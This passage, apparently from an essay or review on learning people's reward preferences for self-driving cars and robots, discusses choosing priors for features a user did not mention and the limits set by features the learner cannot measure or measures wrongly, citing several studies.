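Being careful gains 3.4 if distance matters and loses 0.2 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance that distance matters is above 0.2 / 3.6, or about 6%. By the earlier estimates, an unmentioned feature has a 36% chance of mattering after an open question and about a 5% chance after a direct question about it. The car should clearly protect distance in the first case, while being careful makes little difference in the second.

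That calculation covers only one feature, and the drawbacks add up as more are included. A car that keeps speed, position on the road and everything else close to normal has little freedom left to improve its lane-keeping. Flat priors on all six unnamed features would also require many more comparisons. At four per feature, as in the first table, the learner would need 24, more than the 20 that Basu and colleagues' participants answered for each method.

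Flat priors would be reasonable for features where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as distance to other cars. For the rest, a prior like the one in the fourth row of that table would let the learner mostly ignore a feature without ruling out a large weight.

### Features the learner doesn't measure

None of these priors can protect a feature that the learner cannot measure. Katz and colleagues' network, for instance, received the distance between the two cars but not which one was in front, so the feature it learned for one driver gave the same value to being ahead of the other car as to being behind it. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, they found that this driver preferred to be in front. More comparisons could not have revealed this preference with the original inputs.

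The network also evaluates each moment of a drive separately. It receives the car's speed but not how quickly the speed is changing, so it cannot directly represent a preference for smooth braking.

A feature can also be on the list but measure the wrong thing. In a demonstration with a real robot arm carrying a knife, Merker and colleagues defined distance to the stove as distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well. A flat prior would let the robot learn how much this distance matters to someone, but not that it is the wrong measure.

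Staying close to ordinary behaviour partly protects even unmeasured features, if ordinary behaviour already does well on them. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their method, one that covered every reward with the right correlation and one that covered only weighted sums of known features. They tested both on rewards that included features absent from training, such as the political cost of a lockdown. The first version did almost as well as before, while the second lost much of its advantage.
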